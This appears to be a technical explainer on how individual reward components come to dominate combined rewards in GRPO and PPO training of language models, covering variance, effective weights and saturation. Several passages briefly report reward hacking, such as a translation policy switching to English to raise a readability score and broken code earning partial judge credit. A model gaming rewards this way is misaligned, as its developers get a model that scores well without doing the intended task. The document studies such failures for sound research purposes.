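# How one reward component comes to dominate a combined training reward: scale, variance and saturation

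## What is a combined reward, and how does training turn it into updates?

A combined reward is the sum of several scores for the same response. Developers use it in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a language model writes responses, receives a score for each, and shifts towards the kinds of response that scored well. Each score in the sum, called a reward component, covers something developers want, such as a correct answer, text that people like, a particular layout, a reasonable length or no harmful content. Developers add the components together because the usual algorithms use one number per response.

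Combined rewards grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, used one learned model of human preferences to score every response. Reasoning models then introduced rewards based on checks a program can run, such as whether the answer to a maths problem is right. Adding a second or third check to a program is easy, and by January 2026 Liu, Dong and colleagues described the standard approach to several rewards, in *GDPO*, as summing them and running the usual algorithm on the total.

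### One round of training

Researchers call the model being trained the policy because, for any prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible response. In each round of training, the policy answers a batch of prompts, often several times each, and code or scoring models give every response a reward. The algorithm compares each reward with an estimate of the expected reward, then adjusts the policy's parameters to make responses above the estimate more probable and those below it less probable. The updated policy answers the next batch.

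*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a preliminary reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with a two-part reward. The run lasted 10,400 steps, and each step used 16 sampled responses to each of 32 questions, or 512 responses. An accuracy reward compared the final answer with a reference answer, or ran the submitted code against test cases. A format reward checked that the model had put its reasoning between designated tags. DeepSeek added the two with equal weight, and neither graded the reasoning itself. Over the run, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

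### The components and their sum

A verifier is a program or grader that checks a response and returns pass or fail, usually 1 or 0. DeepSeek's accuracy reward for maths worked this way, and most format checks also return 1 or 0. Some length checks return 1 under a token limit and 0 over it, while others give a score that falls gradually as the response grows. Rule-based scores can also have wider scales. In one experiment, Liu and colleagues paired a format reward of 0 or 1 with a correctness reward from −3 to 3, based on how well the model's calls to external tools matched the correct ones.

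A reward model is a neural network that developers train on pairs of responses, where a person or another model has picked the better of the two. Its score has no floor or ceiling. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the predicted probability that one response beats another as 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the first response's score minus the second's. A gap of 1 gives a probability of 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The formula uses only the gap, so the scores have no natural zero, and adding 50 to all of them would not change any prediction. The InstructGPT team therefore shifted the scores before reinforcement learning so that human-written demonstrations averaged 0.

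Developers can add safety to the combined reward through a trained reward model or a fixed penalty. DeepSeek trained a separate safety reward model on 106,000 prompts with responses that annotators had marked safe or unsafe. A penalty is a cruder method, in which the training code subtracts a fixed amount whenever a classifier flags the response. The developer picks the amount, so a penalty of 10 can be combined with a verifier that gives a reward of 1.

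The combined reward is then a weighted sum:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Here r₁ is the response's score on the first component, w₁ is the coefficient the developers give it, and n is the number of components. *Follow the Clues, Frame the Truth* (2026), a paper on emotion recognition, gives a fairly typical example with six components, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Accuracy has a weight of 4.0, the two components for evidence and grounding have 2.0 each, citations have 1.0, and two checks on layout and reasoning structure have 0.5 each. The weights came from a coarse search on validation data. They add up to 10, but accuracy does not generally make up 40% of the training signal, because a component's real share, its effective weight, also depends on how much its scores differ between responses.

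For the full R1 model, DeepSeek added a reward for language consistency (the fraction of words in the intended language) and used reward models to score responses to general prompts. It used the reward models' preference-based scores only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final reinforcement learning stage, because it had found that longer training on them could lead to reward hacking, where the policy earns high scores without doing what the developers wanted.

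### From reward to advantage

A raw reward is hard to interpret on its own. Scoring 1 is impressive on a question the policy nearly always gets wrong, and unremarkable on one it always gets right. So the algorithms work with the advantage, which is how much better than expected a response scored:

A = R − b

The baseline b is the reward expected for that prompt. The basic policy-gradient method changes the parameters in proportion to A × ∇ log π(y | x), where A is the advantage and the gradient is the direction in parameter space that makes response y to prompt x more probable. A positive advantage moves the policy in that direction, and a negative one moves it the opposite way. The size of the update is proportional to the size of the advantage, so an advantage of zero contributes nothing.

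Subtracting a baseline leaves the average update unchanged, as the textbook shows. Intuitively, the probabilities of all possible responses must sum to 1, so an equal upward push on every response cancels out. In any finite sample the cancellation is imperfect and leaves noise, much of which a good baseline removes.

PPO (proximal policy optimization) gets its baseline from a second network, called the value network or critic, which uses the prompt and the text so far to predict the reward still to come. In the simplest setting, the advantage of each token is the final reward minus that prediction, so different tokens in the same response get different advantages. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) also introduced a limit on the size of each update. Once a token's probability has moved by more than a set fraction in the favoured direction, the incentive to move it further disappears.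 This clipping acts on probabilities and is separate from clipping rewards. The main drawback of PPO for language models is the extra memory and computation, since the value network is usually about as large as the policy. The value network also has to predict the outcome of a long chain of reasoning from a fragment of it. PPO is also sensitive to its settings. In DeepSeek's test on maths problems, it did considerably worse than the alternative below at a common default setting, but came close to matching it after tuning.

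GRPO, or group relative policy optimization, drops the value network. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it, and Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, describe training of this group-relative kind as the de facto standard for reasoning models. The policy answers the same prompt several times, and these responses form a group. The advantage of response i is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ

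where μ is the mean of the group's rewards and σ is their standard deviation. Every token in the response receives the same Aᵢ. Group sizes vary a lot: DeepSeekMath used 64 responses per question, DeepSeek-R1 used 16, and Wang and colleagues used 4 in their maths experiments. GRPO keeps PPO's limit on probability changes.

### Why only differences count

The mean of a set of numbers is their sum divided by how many there are. The variance is the average of their squared distances from the mean. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so it has the same units as the original numbers. It measures how spread out the numbers are, and is zero when they are all identical.

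Suppose three responses have rewards 0, 1 and 5. The mean is 2, so the differences from it are −2, −1 and 3. Their squares are 4, 1 and 9, which average to about 4.67, and the square root of that is 2.16. Dividing each difference by 2.16 gives advantages of −0.93, −0.46 and 1.39.

If we add 10 to every reward, the rewards become 10, 11 and 15 and the mean becomes 12. The distances from the mean are still −2, −1 and 3, so the update doesn't change. A reward that is the same for every response in the group therefore has no influence on the update, however large it is.

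Multiplying all three rewards by 10 makes no difference either, because the distances and the standard deviation both grow tenfold. *ViRA* (2026) proves this invariance for GRPO in general. *SetGRPO* (2026) reports that, in a direct test on frozen groups of responses, shifting all the rewards or multiplying them by a positive number did not systematically change the training coefficients.

The same thing happens with DeepSeek's two-part reward, a more realistic case. Suppose the format and accuracy rewards are each 1 or 0, all 16 responses to a question have the correct format, and four have the correct answer. The totals are 2 for four responses and 1 for the other twelve, which gives advantages of 1.73 and −0.58. If we delete the format reward, the totals become 1 and 0, and the advantages stay the same. *Self-Evolving Spatial Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Geometric Logic Consistency*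 (2026) treats the combination of pass/fail accuracy and a format reward that is constant across the group as a special case in its analysis of normalization.

Dividing by the standard deviation enlarges small differences, which matters a great deal for combined rewards. *ViRA* considers a group of 12 in which eleven responses tie and one scores slightly lower. The low scorer gets an advantage of −3.32 whether it fell short by 1 point or by a thousandth of a point. A wrong answer in a group where half the answers are right gets only −1. When every reward in the group is identical, the formula gives zero divided by zero. According to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026), implementations either add a small constant to the denominator or skip the group, and in both cases the group contributes nothing to the update.

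Published numbers do not always match because some code computes the standard deviation by dividing the sum of squared deviations by the group size, as above, and some divides by the group size minus one. For rewards of 0 and 1 in a group of two, these give advantages of ±1 and ±0.71 respectively. *OR Else* (2026) lists the convention, along with group size and reward diversity, among the things that affect the quality of the estimate. Within a group, the choice multiplies all the advantages by the same factor, which differs from 1 by only about 3% at 16 responses.

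### The KL penalty

PPO and GRPO runs often include a KL penalty, which penalizes the policy for moving away from the model it started from. The penalty is based on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The InstructGPT team used it to reduce over-optimization of the reward model. A coefficient, β, sets the penalty's strength, and lowering it lets the policy move further from its starting point to increase reward.

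PPO and GRPO apply the KL penalty in different places. PPO traditionally subtracts it from the reward at each token, which in effect makes it another reward component. In plain PPO, multiplying all the other rewards by 10 therefore makes the penalty ten times weaker relative to them. The DeepSeek-R1 report also notes that the per-token penalties add up over the response and so may act as a hidden penalty on length. GRPO puts the KL penalty in the training objective as a separate term outside the advantage, and rescaling the rewards does not change their balance with the penalty.

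The penalty has been shrinking. DeepSeekMath set β to 0.04. DeepSeek-R1 set it to 0.001 and also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. According to the textbook, many reasoning runs now turn the penalty off. The survey by Shen and colleagues includes the example of DAPO, a GRPO variant that omits the penalty on the reasoning that long training should move the policy far from its starting point.

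### How a single component comes to dominate

Rescaling the total reward does not change GRPO's updates, but rescaling an individual component can.

A component with a large range can outweigh the others because its numbers are bigger. *MO-GRPO* (2025) shows that rescaling components separately can reverse which of two responses GRPO prefers. Suppose one response scores 1 for correctness and 0.2 for style, and another scores 0 and 0.8. The first has the higher total, 1.2 to 0.8. If style is scored from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, the second has the higher total, 8 to 3, although the judgments of both responses are the same. *What to Edit Next* (2026), which trains a system to suggest image edits using five rewards, normalizes each reward separately for this reason.

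A large variance within the group has the same effect even when the range is modest, because advantages depend only on differences between scores. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) analyses an extreme case in AI agents. When every attempt in a group fails the task, a small bonus for something else may be almost the only score that still varies. Dividing by the standard deviation then scales the differences in that bonus up to the usual size of an advantage, which cancels the small coefficient the designers gave it.

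The remaining route is saturation, where nearly all responses already earn a component's maximum, so their scores on it barely differ. An easy component can drive the early updates, while responses still differ on it, and then contribute little once the policy has mastered it. Liu and colleagues found that when one objective is much easier than the rest, the model often focuses on maximizing it regardless of the assigned weights.

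Wang and colleagues measure a component's saturation as the distance from its minimum to its batch average, divided by the distance from its minimum to its maximum. An average of 1.5 on the −3 to 3 tool-calling scale gives (1.5 + 3)/6, or 0.75, and a format check that 98% of responses pass gives 0.98. They warn that a component this close to its maximum can still have substantial influence if its scores vary within some groups. For example, if 2% of responses fail the format check at random, about 28% of groups of 16 will contain at least one failure. If such a group has exactly one failure and all 16 answers are wrong, the badly formatted response gets an advantage of −3.87 and the other fifteen wrong answers get small positive advantages.

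## What decides how much each component counts?

A component's influence on a GRPO update depends on how much its scores differ within the group, relative to how much the total rewards differ. *AeSlides* (Pan, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training a language model to lay out presentation slides, derives this from the advantage formula in an appendix.

### Splitting the advantage into components

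Let cᵢₖ be response i's score on component k, after multiplying by the coefficient wₖ. The response's total reward Rᵢ is the sum of these scores. GRPO subtracts the group's mean total, μ, and since the mean of a sum is the sum of the means, each component loses its own group mean μₖ:

Rᵢ − μ = (cᵢ₁ − μ₁) + (cᵢ₂ − μ₂) + … + (cᵢₙ − μₙ)

GRPO then divides by σ, the standard deviation of the totals. Take a single term of the sum, and multiply and divide it by σₖ, the component's own spread within the group:

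(cᵢₖ − μₖ) / σ = (σₖ / σ) × (cᵢₖ − μₖ) / σₖ

The last factor is the standardized component, zᵢₖ. It has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every group, whatever scale the original scores had. All the information about scale is now in σₖ/σ, which is the effective weight, eₖ. The advantage is therefore

Aᵢ = e₁zᵢ₁ + e₂zᵢ₂ + … + eₙzᵢₙ

This is exact for any group whose totals are not all equal, however the scores are distributed. A component with zero spread adds nothing to any response's advantage, so it can be dropped before dividing.

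The component's mean has no effect, just as a constant added to every reward had none. The nominal weight matters only because it multiplies the spread. A coefficient of 4 on a component whose raw scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 gives σₖ = 0.4, while a coefficient of 1 on a component with a raw standard deviation of 2 gives σₖ = 2, so the component with the smaller coefficient has five times the influence.

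A component's influence can change from group to group even though its coefficient stays fixed. If a fraction p of the group passes a pass/fail check, the check's spread is √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.5 when half the responses pass, 0.3 when 90% pass, and 0 when all pass or all fail. When the spread is 0, another component can take over the update however small its coefficient, as the bonus does in groups of failed agent attempts. *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) uses this effect by adding a reward for diverse answers. When the answers in a group are all right or all wrong, diversity has an effective weight of exactly 1, so the policy still learns from the group.

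### A group of four responses

Suppose the policy answers a maths question four times. A verifier gives 1 to the two correct answers and 0 to the two wrong ones, and a reward model scores how much people would like each response. Both components have a coefficient of 1.

| Response | Verifier | Reward model | Total | Total minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
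| 2 (correct) | 1 | −1 | 0 | −2 | −1.41 |
| 3 (wrong) | 0 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1.41 |
| 4 (wrong) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Training pushes hardest to make response 3 more likely, although it is wrong, and makes response 2 less likely, although it is correct. Responses 1 and 4 have the same total reward and both have zero advantage, even though only one of them is correct. *GDEPO* (2026) proves more generally that a correct response can receive a negative advantage because of the other components.

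The standard deviation is 0.50 for the verifier's scores, 1.80 for the reward model's scores and 1.41 for the totals. Dividing each component's standard deviation by that of the totals gives the verifier an effective weight of 0.50/1.41 = 0.35 and the reward model 1.80/1.41 = 1.27. Response 3 has standardized scores of −1 from the verifier and 1.39 from the reward model, so its advantage is 0.35 × (−1) + 1.27 × 1.39, or about 1.41.

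Doubling the verifier's coefficient changes the totals to 3, 1, 4 and 2, but response 3 still has the largest advantage and response 2 still has the most negative one. Response 2 has a positive advantage only when the coefficient is above 5, because the reward model's scores for responses 3 and 2 differ by 5.

### How large a difference in spread is enough?

Pan and colleagues simulated groups of eight responses with four reward components. They kept the scales of three components fixed, raised the standard deviation of the fourth, and measured the correlation between the fourth component and the final advantage. The fourth component dominated the advantage once its standard deviation was roughly three times the others'. As the ratio grew further, the advantage became almost a linear function of that component.

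The formula gives about the same answer. If the components are uncorrelated, their variances add up to the variance of the total, so the effective weights are easy to compute for three components with a spread of 1 and one with a larger spread:

| Spread of the large component | Its effective weight | Effective weight of each other component |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.38 |
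| 3 | 0.87 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.10 |

At a ratio of 3 with three small components, the large component accounts for three quarters of the total's variance. There is no sharp change at 3, and the threshold for dominance depends on the number of components. With nine small components, the same ratio gives the large one an effective weight of only 0.71.

*MO-GRPO* shows this effect in translation experiments that combined BLEURT, a learned measure of translation accuracy, with jReadability, a formula for how easy Japanese text is to read. In the training run the paper plots, readability consistently had the larger standard deviation. After GRPO training from English to Japanese, a Llama model's readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90, while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In the paper's example output, the model wrote English instead of Japanese and earned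 a readability score of 0.99. A separate AI judge preferred the trained model's translations to the original model's only 35.6% of the time. A Japanese-specialized model also lost accuracy, but the judge preferred its trained version 66% of the time.

A component with a large spread can carry little information. *MO-GRPO* also includes a toy problem in which a small network chooses among 50 options and receives three rewards. Each reward is the same underlying value for the chosen option plus noise, with standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. The noisiest reward is the least informative, yet the formula gives it the most influence. GRPO failed to learn the two less noisy rewards, or learned them slowly.

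### Why effective weights need not add to 1

In the four-response group, the effective weights are 0.35 and 1.27, which add to 1.63 before rounding. They are not percentages and can add to more than 1, because the spread of a sum is usually smaller than the sum of the spreads. A response that scores high on one component often has an average or low score on another.

Covariance measures this. For each response, multiply its distance from the mean on one component by its distance from the mean on the other, then average over the group. The result is positive if the components tend to rise together and negative if one tends to rise as the other falls. For two components, the variance of the total is

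σ² = σ₁² + σ₂² + 2 × cov(1, 2)

With more components, every pair adds one such covariance term. In the example, the reward model gives the wrong answers higher scores, and the covariance is −0.75. The total's variance is therefore 0.25 + 3.25 − 1.50 = 2.00. Effective weights add up to exactly 1 only when the components that vary are perfectly positively correlated, and to more than 1 otherwise.

Suppose instead that the reward model gives its scores of 4 and 2 to the correct answers, and 1 and −1 to the wrong ones. Each component's spread is unchanged, but the covariance is now +0.75 and the total's variance is 5. The effective weights drop to 0.22 and 0.81. Disagreement between components makes the denominator smaller and increases every effective weight, while agreement does the opposite. In *CorrGRPO*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) see this as a useful feature of GRPO because it adjusts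 the size of updates to how the rewards relate to each other, but they note that the component with the largest scale usually controls the adjustment. In their three-component example, one component's variance makes up 91.1% of the total's variance. They propose a different denominator, based on correlations.

The shrinking denominator can also do harm. Chen, van Krieken and colleagues (2026), in *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning*, warn that negative covariance can push it towards zero, which turns noise into large advantages. Suppose the verifier scores are again 1, 1, 0, 0 and the shortness scores are 0, 0.1, 1, 1. The totals are 1, 1.1, 1 and 1, so the two components almost cancel, and their effective weights are about 11.5 and 11.0. Response 2 receives an advantage of 1.73 and the other three get −0.58 because of a difference of 0.1 in shortness. The advantages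 within a group always have a standard deviation of 1, so these are large relative to the reward differences that produced them.

Effective weights also leave out direction. *MO-GRPO* derives the correlation between a component and the advantage, which includes the covariances:

corr(component k, A) = (σₖ² + sum of its covariances with the other components) / (σ × σₖ)

In the four-response group, the reward model's correlation with the combined reward is (3.25 − 0.75)/(1.41 × 1.80) = 0.98, and the verifier's is (0.25 − 0.75)/(1.41 × 0.50) = −0.71. Although the verifier has a positive effective weight, responses with higher verifier scores tend to get lower advantages, so training on this question pushes against correctness.

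### What dividing by the total's spread changes

Every component in a group has the same denominator, σ, so dividing by it doesn't change the ratio between components. In the four-response group, the reward model has 3.6 times the verifier's influence both before the division (1.80 against 0.50) and after it (1.27 against 0.35).

Leaving out the division therefore does not rebalance the components. In the *MO-GRPO* experiments, which trained a Llama model to translate into Chinese with accuracy and readability rewards, the share of outputs that weren't in Chinese rose from 14.7% to 68.7% under GRPO and to 70.7% under Dr. GRPO, which subtracts the group mean but does not divide. Similarly, in Liu and colleagues' tool-calling experiment, GRPO without the division matched the gains in correctness but failed to converge on the format reward.

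The division does affect how groups compare with each other, because it enlarges small differences in reward. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a paper on recommender systems, shows that dividing by the group's own spread gives every group the same total of squared advantages, unless its rewards are all equal. Dividing by the spread of the whole batch instead gives each group a total proportional to its variance. GRPO uses the group's own spread, so a group whose rewards barely differ counts as much as a group with real successes and failures.

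Whether that is good depends on how reliable the small differences are. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each reward as a true value plus noise. When the true values are close together, dividing by the spread mostly magnifies the noise. The paper found that removing the division improved results with dense, noisy rewards, such as those from reward models, but made little difference on maths problems with exact pass/fail rewards.

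### Spread within a group and spread across prompts

The spreads above are all within one group. The spread over a whole dataset can be very different because it also includes differences between prompts. Suppose a reward model scores every response to one prompt around 10 and every response to another around −10, with differences of only a few tenths within each group. The standard deviation over both prompts is about 10, but within either group the reward model would have less influence than a verifier that half the responses pass.

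This can easily happen with reward models, which learn only from score gaps between responses to the same prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) point out in *Poolwise* that each prompt can therefore have its own offset, which preference training does not correct. They measure the fraction of a reward model's score variance that lies between prompts rather than within them. If this fraction is high, a designer who sets coefficients from dataset-wide standard deviations would overestimate the reward model's influence.

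The offsets do carry information about which prompts have better responses overall, however, and this helps when choosing data across prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used six open reward models to pick the best 30% of responses from a pool covering many prompts. When they subtracted an estimate of each prompt's average score, the rankings within each prompt stayed the same, but the average human rating of the selected responses fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. GRPO discards the information in the offsets when it subtracts the group mean.

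### Reward variance and the speed of learning

A reward with little spread can also slow learning when it is the only reward. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study policy-gradient training on a single reward model. They define reward variance as the variance of the reward over the policy's own responses to a prompt, averaged over the training prompts, so differences in reward between prompts don't count.

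Their main theorem gives a lower bound on the training time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount. The bound scales as the average reward variance to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance to a thousandth makes the bound ten times higher. This is because low variance makes the gradient small, and the gradient can't grow quickly during training. The result applies to both the reward model's score and the true reward it is meant to approximate.

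An accurate reward model can therefore train a policy poorly. Accuracy is the fraction of response pairs that a reward model ranks correctly, and it doesn't measure the size of the gaps between their scores. Razin and colleagues prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow to improve the true reward, while training with one that gets nearly every ranking wrong can be fast if it gives one good response a much higher score. They also prove that which of two reward models works better can depend on the policy, because a reward model may separate the scores of one policy's likely responses well and barely separate another's. The proofs assume exact gradients and tiny steps, and the two comparisons of reward models also assume a simplified policy with a separate parameter for every possible response.

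Their experiments with real language models used five reward models trained for a policy with 2.8 billion parameters. They built a sixth by compressing the gaps in the "true" reward (a strong reward model standing in for human judgment) without changing its rankings. On a common scale, the variances were 0.314 to 0.630 for the five trained models and 0.111 for the compressed one. Across the runs, variance correlated at 0.98 with the increase in the training reward after one epoch and at 0.83 with the increase in the true reward. The true reward's increase correlated at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses and most strongly, at 0.94, with the average of variance and accuracy. Training on the compressed model, despite its perfect rankings, improved the true reward significantly more slowly than training on less accurate models.

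High variance does not guarantee good results. With longer training on an imperfect reward model, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. One public reward model had the highest variance for every policy in the experiments, and its own score increased the most, but the true reward did not improve as much because the model was inaccurate.

Other work builds on the link between variance and training speed. *MMR1* (2025) proves, for the basic policy-gradient method, that the expected improvement on a prompt is at least proportional to its reward variance, and takes variance into account when sampling training prompts. *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (2025) adjusts the rewards to increase their variance before GRPO uses them, citing the theorem of Razin and colleagues as the reason this should speed up training. That theorem only gives a minimum time,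 so raising the variance lowers the minimum but doesn't guarantee faster training.

GRPO divides by the group's spread, which cancels the overall scale of the rewards. Razin and colleagues ran their main experiments with RLOO, which compares each response with the average of the others and does not divide. They also ran GRPO and report that the theory's implications carry over. In a combined reward, the division doesn't help a component with a small spread, because it scales every component by the same factor. That component will still tend to be learned slowly, as in the toy problem with three noisy rewards.

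### What to log during training

Average reward curves alone don't show which component dominates, because the averages cancel out when the advantage is computed. The total can keep rising while one component gets worse, as the translation accuracy score did.

The most useful quantities to record are each component's within-group standard deviation after applying its coefficient, and its effective weight. The training code already has the component scores, so this takes almost no extra computation. The median over groups is safer than the mean, since components that nearly cancel can produce effective weights like the 11.5 above. The correlation between each component and the advantage is also worth recording, because it can reveal a component that training is pushing against.

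Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization*, condense the spreads into one number for balance:

(σ₁ + … + σₙ)² / (n × (σ₁² + … + σₙ²))

This number equals 1 when all the components have the same spread and 1/n when only one of them varies. The four-response group scores 0.76, and the possible range for two components is 0.5 to 1. The highest score means equal influence, which the designers may not want, so a falling value is a reason to look at the individual spreads but doesn't prove a fault.

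Bai and colleagues also track two measures of how evenly the update is spread over responses. One is the largest share of the group's total absolute advantage held by a single response. The other, effective participation, is 1/(G × Σpⱼ²), where G is the group size and pⱼ is response j's share. In the four-response group, responses 2 and 3 each have a share of one half, so participation is 0.5 and half the group provides the whole signal. A rare failure on an easy check would give one response a very large share.

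It also helps to count the groups in which a component, or the total, does not vary. When a vision-language model scored the slides, Pan and colleagues had to discard about 30% of their groups because the total rewards within each were identical. With rule-based measurements and separate normalization of each component, 0.14% of groups had identical totals.

Correlations between pairs of components show where covariance is changing the denominator. Bai and colleagues found non-negligible correlations in their code, writing and maths tasks, such as between correctness and length. They trained on several kinds of task at once and used different components for each, with correctness and length for maths, and length, a reward model and a checklist of criteria for general writing. In a run like that, all of these measurements need to be made separately for each task, because two components could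 look balanced on average when each dominates on its own kind of prompt.

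## What happens when a pass/fail check is added to a reward model's score?

A verifier's scores for responses to the same prompt can differ by only a limited amount, and on some prompts they do not differ at all, while a reward model's scores nearly always differ. If developers simply add the two scores, the verifier has the most influence on prompts of medium difficulty, and the reward model dominates on the easiest and hardest ones. Many developers face some version of this problem because, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes, models trained heavily on verifiable rewards still get a lot of preference-based training.

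### How the pass rate sets the balance

At a pass rate of p, the verifier's mean score is p. Each pass lies 1 − p above the mean and each fail lies p below it, so the variance is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p). The spread is the square root of the variance, √(p(1 − p)), which is at most 0.5.

A reward model has no such ceiling. Its score is a log-odds figure, and its spread depends on the reward model, the prompt and the policy. Suppose the spread is 1 and the scores are unrelated to correctness. With both coefficients at 1, the balance is:

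| Pass rate | Verifier's spread | Verifier's effective weight | Reward model's effective weight | Verifier coefficient needed for equal spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 2 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.96 | 3.3 |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 10 |
| 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | none |

Even at the pass rate where the verifier has the most influence, the reward model has twice as much. Changing the coefficient doesn't solve this, as the last column shows. A coefficient that balances the two on one prompt is too small or too large on another, and no coefficient can balance them when every response passes or every response fails.

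Adding the reward model weakens the push towards correct answers, because it multiplies the push from the verifier alone by the verifier's effective weight. The push from the verifier alone is already weaker when the pass rate is near 0% or 100%. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) analyses GRPO with only a pass/fail reward and finds that, at pass rate p, the average update is √(p(1 − p)) times the difference between two directions, one that makes correct responses more likely and one that makes wrong responses more likely. If that difference stays the same, the push from the verifier alone is 0.5 at a 50% pass rate and 0.3 at 10%. Adding the reward model reduces these to 0.22 and 0.09.

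The effective weights are the same at pass rates of 10% and 90%, but the effects on training differ. At 10%, the check puts a correct response 0.9 above the group mean, so its advantage is negative only if its reward-model score is more than 0.9 below average. If the scores follow a bell curve, this happens to about 18% of correct responses. At 90%, the check puts a correct response only 0.1 above the mean, and about 46% of correct responses get a negative advantage. On easy prompts, training then mostly sorts correct answers by how much people would like them, which developers may well want. On hard prompts, it mostly sorts wrong answers this way, which is harder to defend.

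The reward model's score dominates more often when groups are small. If the policy passes 10% of the time, 19% of groups of 16 and 43% of groups of eight contain no correct response, so the verifier has no influence in those groups.

### Small differences become full-size advantages

Suppose all four responses to a hard question are wrong and the reward model scores them 0.02, 0.01, 0 and −0.03. The largest gap, 0.05, gives the first response only a 51% chance of beating the last. The scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 0.019, so GRPO gives them advantages of 1.07, 0.53, 0 and −1.60. If the verifier alone scored a group with two right answers and two wrong ones, the advantages would be only 1 and −1.

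If the first response had been correct, the totals would have been 1.02, 0.01, 0 and −0.03, and the advantages 1.73, −0.54, −0.56 and −0.63. The same reward model scores can therefore determine the whole update when every response fails but have almost no effect when one passes.

### Adding the two scores, or replacing one with the other

*Tulu 3* (2024), the Allen Institute for AI's report on an open model family, includes an early test of adding a pass/fail reward to a reward model's score. The team trained with PPO and gave a reward of 10 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, choosing the 10 from pilot experiments. On GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, it compared the pass/fail reward alone with the sum of the two at six strengths of the KL penalty. The pass/fail reward alone did better on GSM8K, and the sum gave noisier results, especially in the average over all evaluations.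 The team recommended against using the reward model's scores.

It is hard to tell from this whether the reward model dominated or just added noise. The 8B model scored 84.3% on GSM8K before this stage. At that pass rate, if a correct answer earns 10, the verifier's reward has a standard deviation of about 3.6. The reward model would have been the minor component if its scores had a standard deviation of 1, but not if it were 5. Initializing PPO's value network from a reward model gave the highest GSM8K scores. The value network only supplies the baseline, so the reward model's preferences don't enter the reward that way.

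Some later developers used the reward model only late in training. Alibaba (2025) announced QwQ-32B, a reasoning model trained with both a general reward model and rule-based verifiers, but gave no scaling rule. Qwen, the Alibaba team behind the model, reported that a first stage improved maths and coding, and that a short second stage with the reward model and some verifiers improved instruction following, alignment with human preferences and agent performance without a significant drop in either. DeepSeek similarly used preference-based scores only for the last 400 steps of R1's training. A short stage limits how far the policy can drift towards responses the reward model scores highly, but it doesn't change the balance between the two rewards within a group.

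*BaseReward* (2025), a paper on reward models for images and text, tests a rule that replaces one score with the other instead of adding them. A response that exactly matches the reference answer gets 1. Any other response gets the reward model's score, put through a sigmoid function that maps it to between 0 and 1. The team trained a model with 3 billion parameters for one epoch, using GRPO with groups of eight, and compared the hybrid with each reward on its own:

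| Training reward | MathVista (visual maths) | LLaVA-Wild (conversation) | WildVision (conversation) | V* (visual detail) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 61.8 | 82.3 | 48.4 | 74.9 |
| Exact match only | 63.1 | 80.3 | 46.4 | 74.8 |
| Reward model only | 60.9 | 84.0 | 54.0 | 75.9 |
| Hybrid | 64.3 | 85.0 | 54.0 | 75.4 |

Training on exact match alone made the model worse at conversation than before, and training on the reward model alone made it slightly worse at maths. The hybrid did best on maths and matched or beat the others on conversation, although the reward model alone was ahead on V*. The gains were a few points on a small model, but they suggest that the two signals can complement each other when the mixing rule scores wrong answers below right ones.

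The rule doesn't guarantee a large gap, though. A wrong answer with a reward-model score of 4 gets 0.98. In the four-response group from the previous section, that would give response 3 an advantage of 0.33 even though it is wrong.

*Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) recommends almost the reverse. Its language-model judge could give partial credit to code that the verifier had already failed for lacking a required function. With a judge weight of 0.5 and a judge score of 0.4, the broken code gets a reward of 0.2, which the paper calls a gradient leak. It suggests setting the judge's score to zero whenever the verifier's is zero, or using the judge only to break ties among outputs that pass.

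The paper's explanation needs a small correction for GRPO, which makes a response more likely only if its reward is above the group mean, not whenever it is positive. But when every response fails, any difference in the judge's scores puts at least one broken response above the mean, so the leak still occurs on hard prompts.

The two recommendations suit different verifiers. An exact-match check fails some answers that are right but worded differently, and a reward model can still give those credit. Code that lacks a required function is broken however good the rest of it looks, so zeroing the judge's score makes sense there. The drawback is that the policy learns nothing from groups with no passing response.

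### Graders that score everything alike

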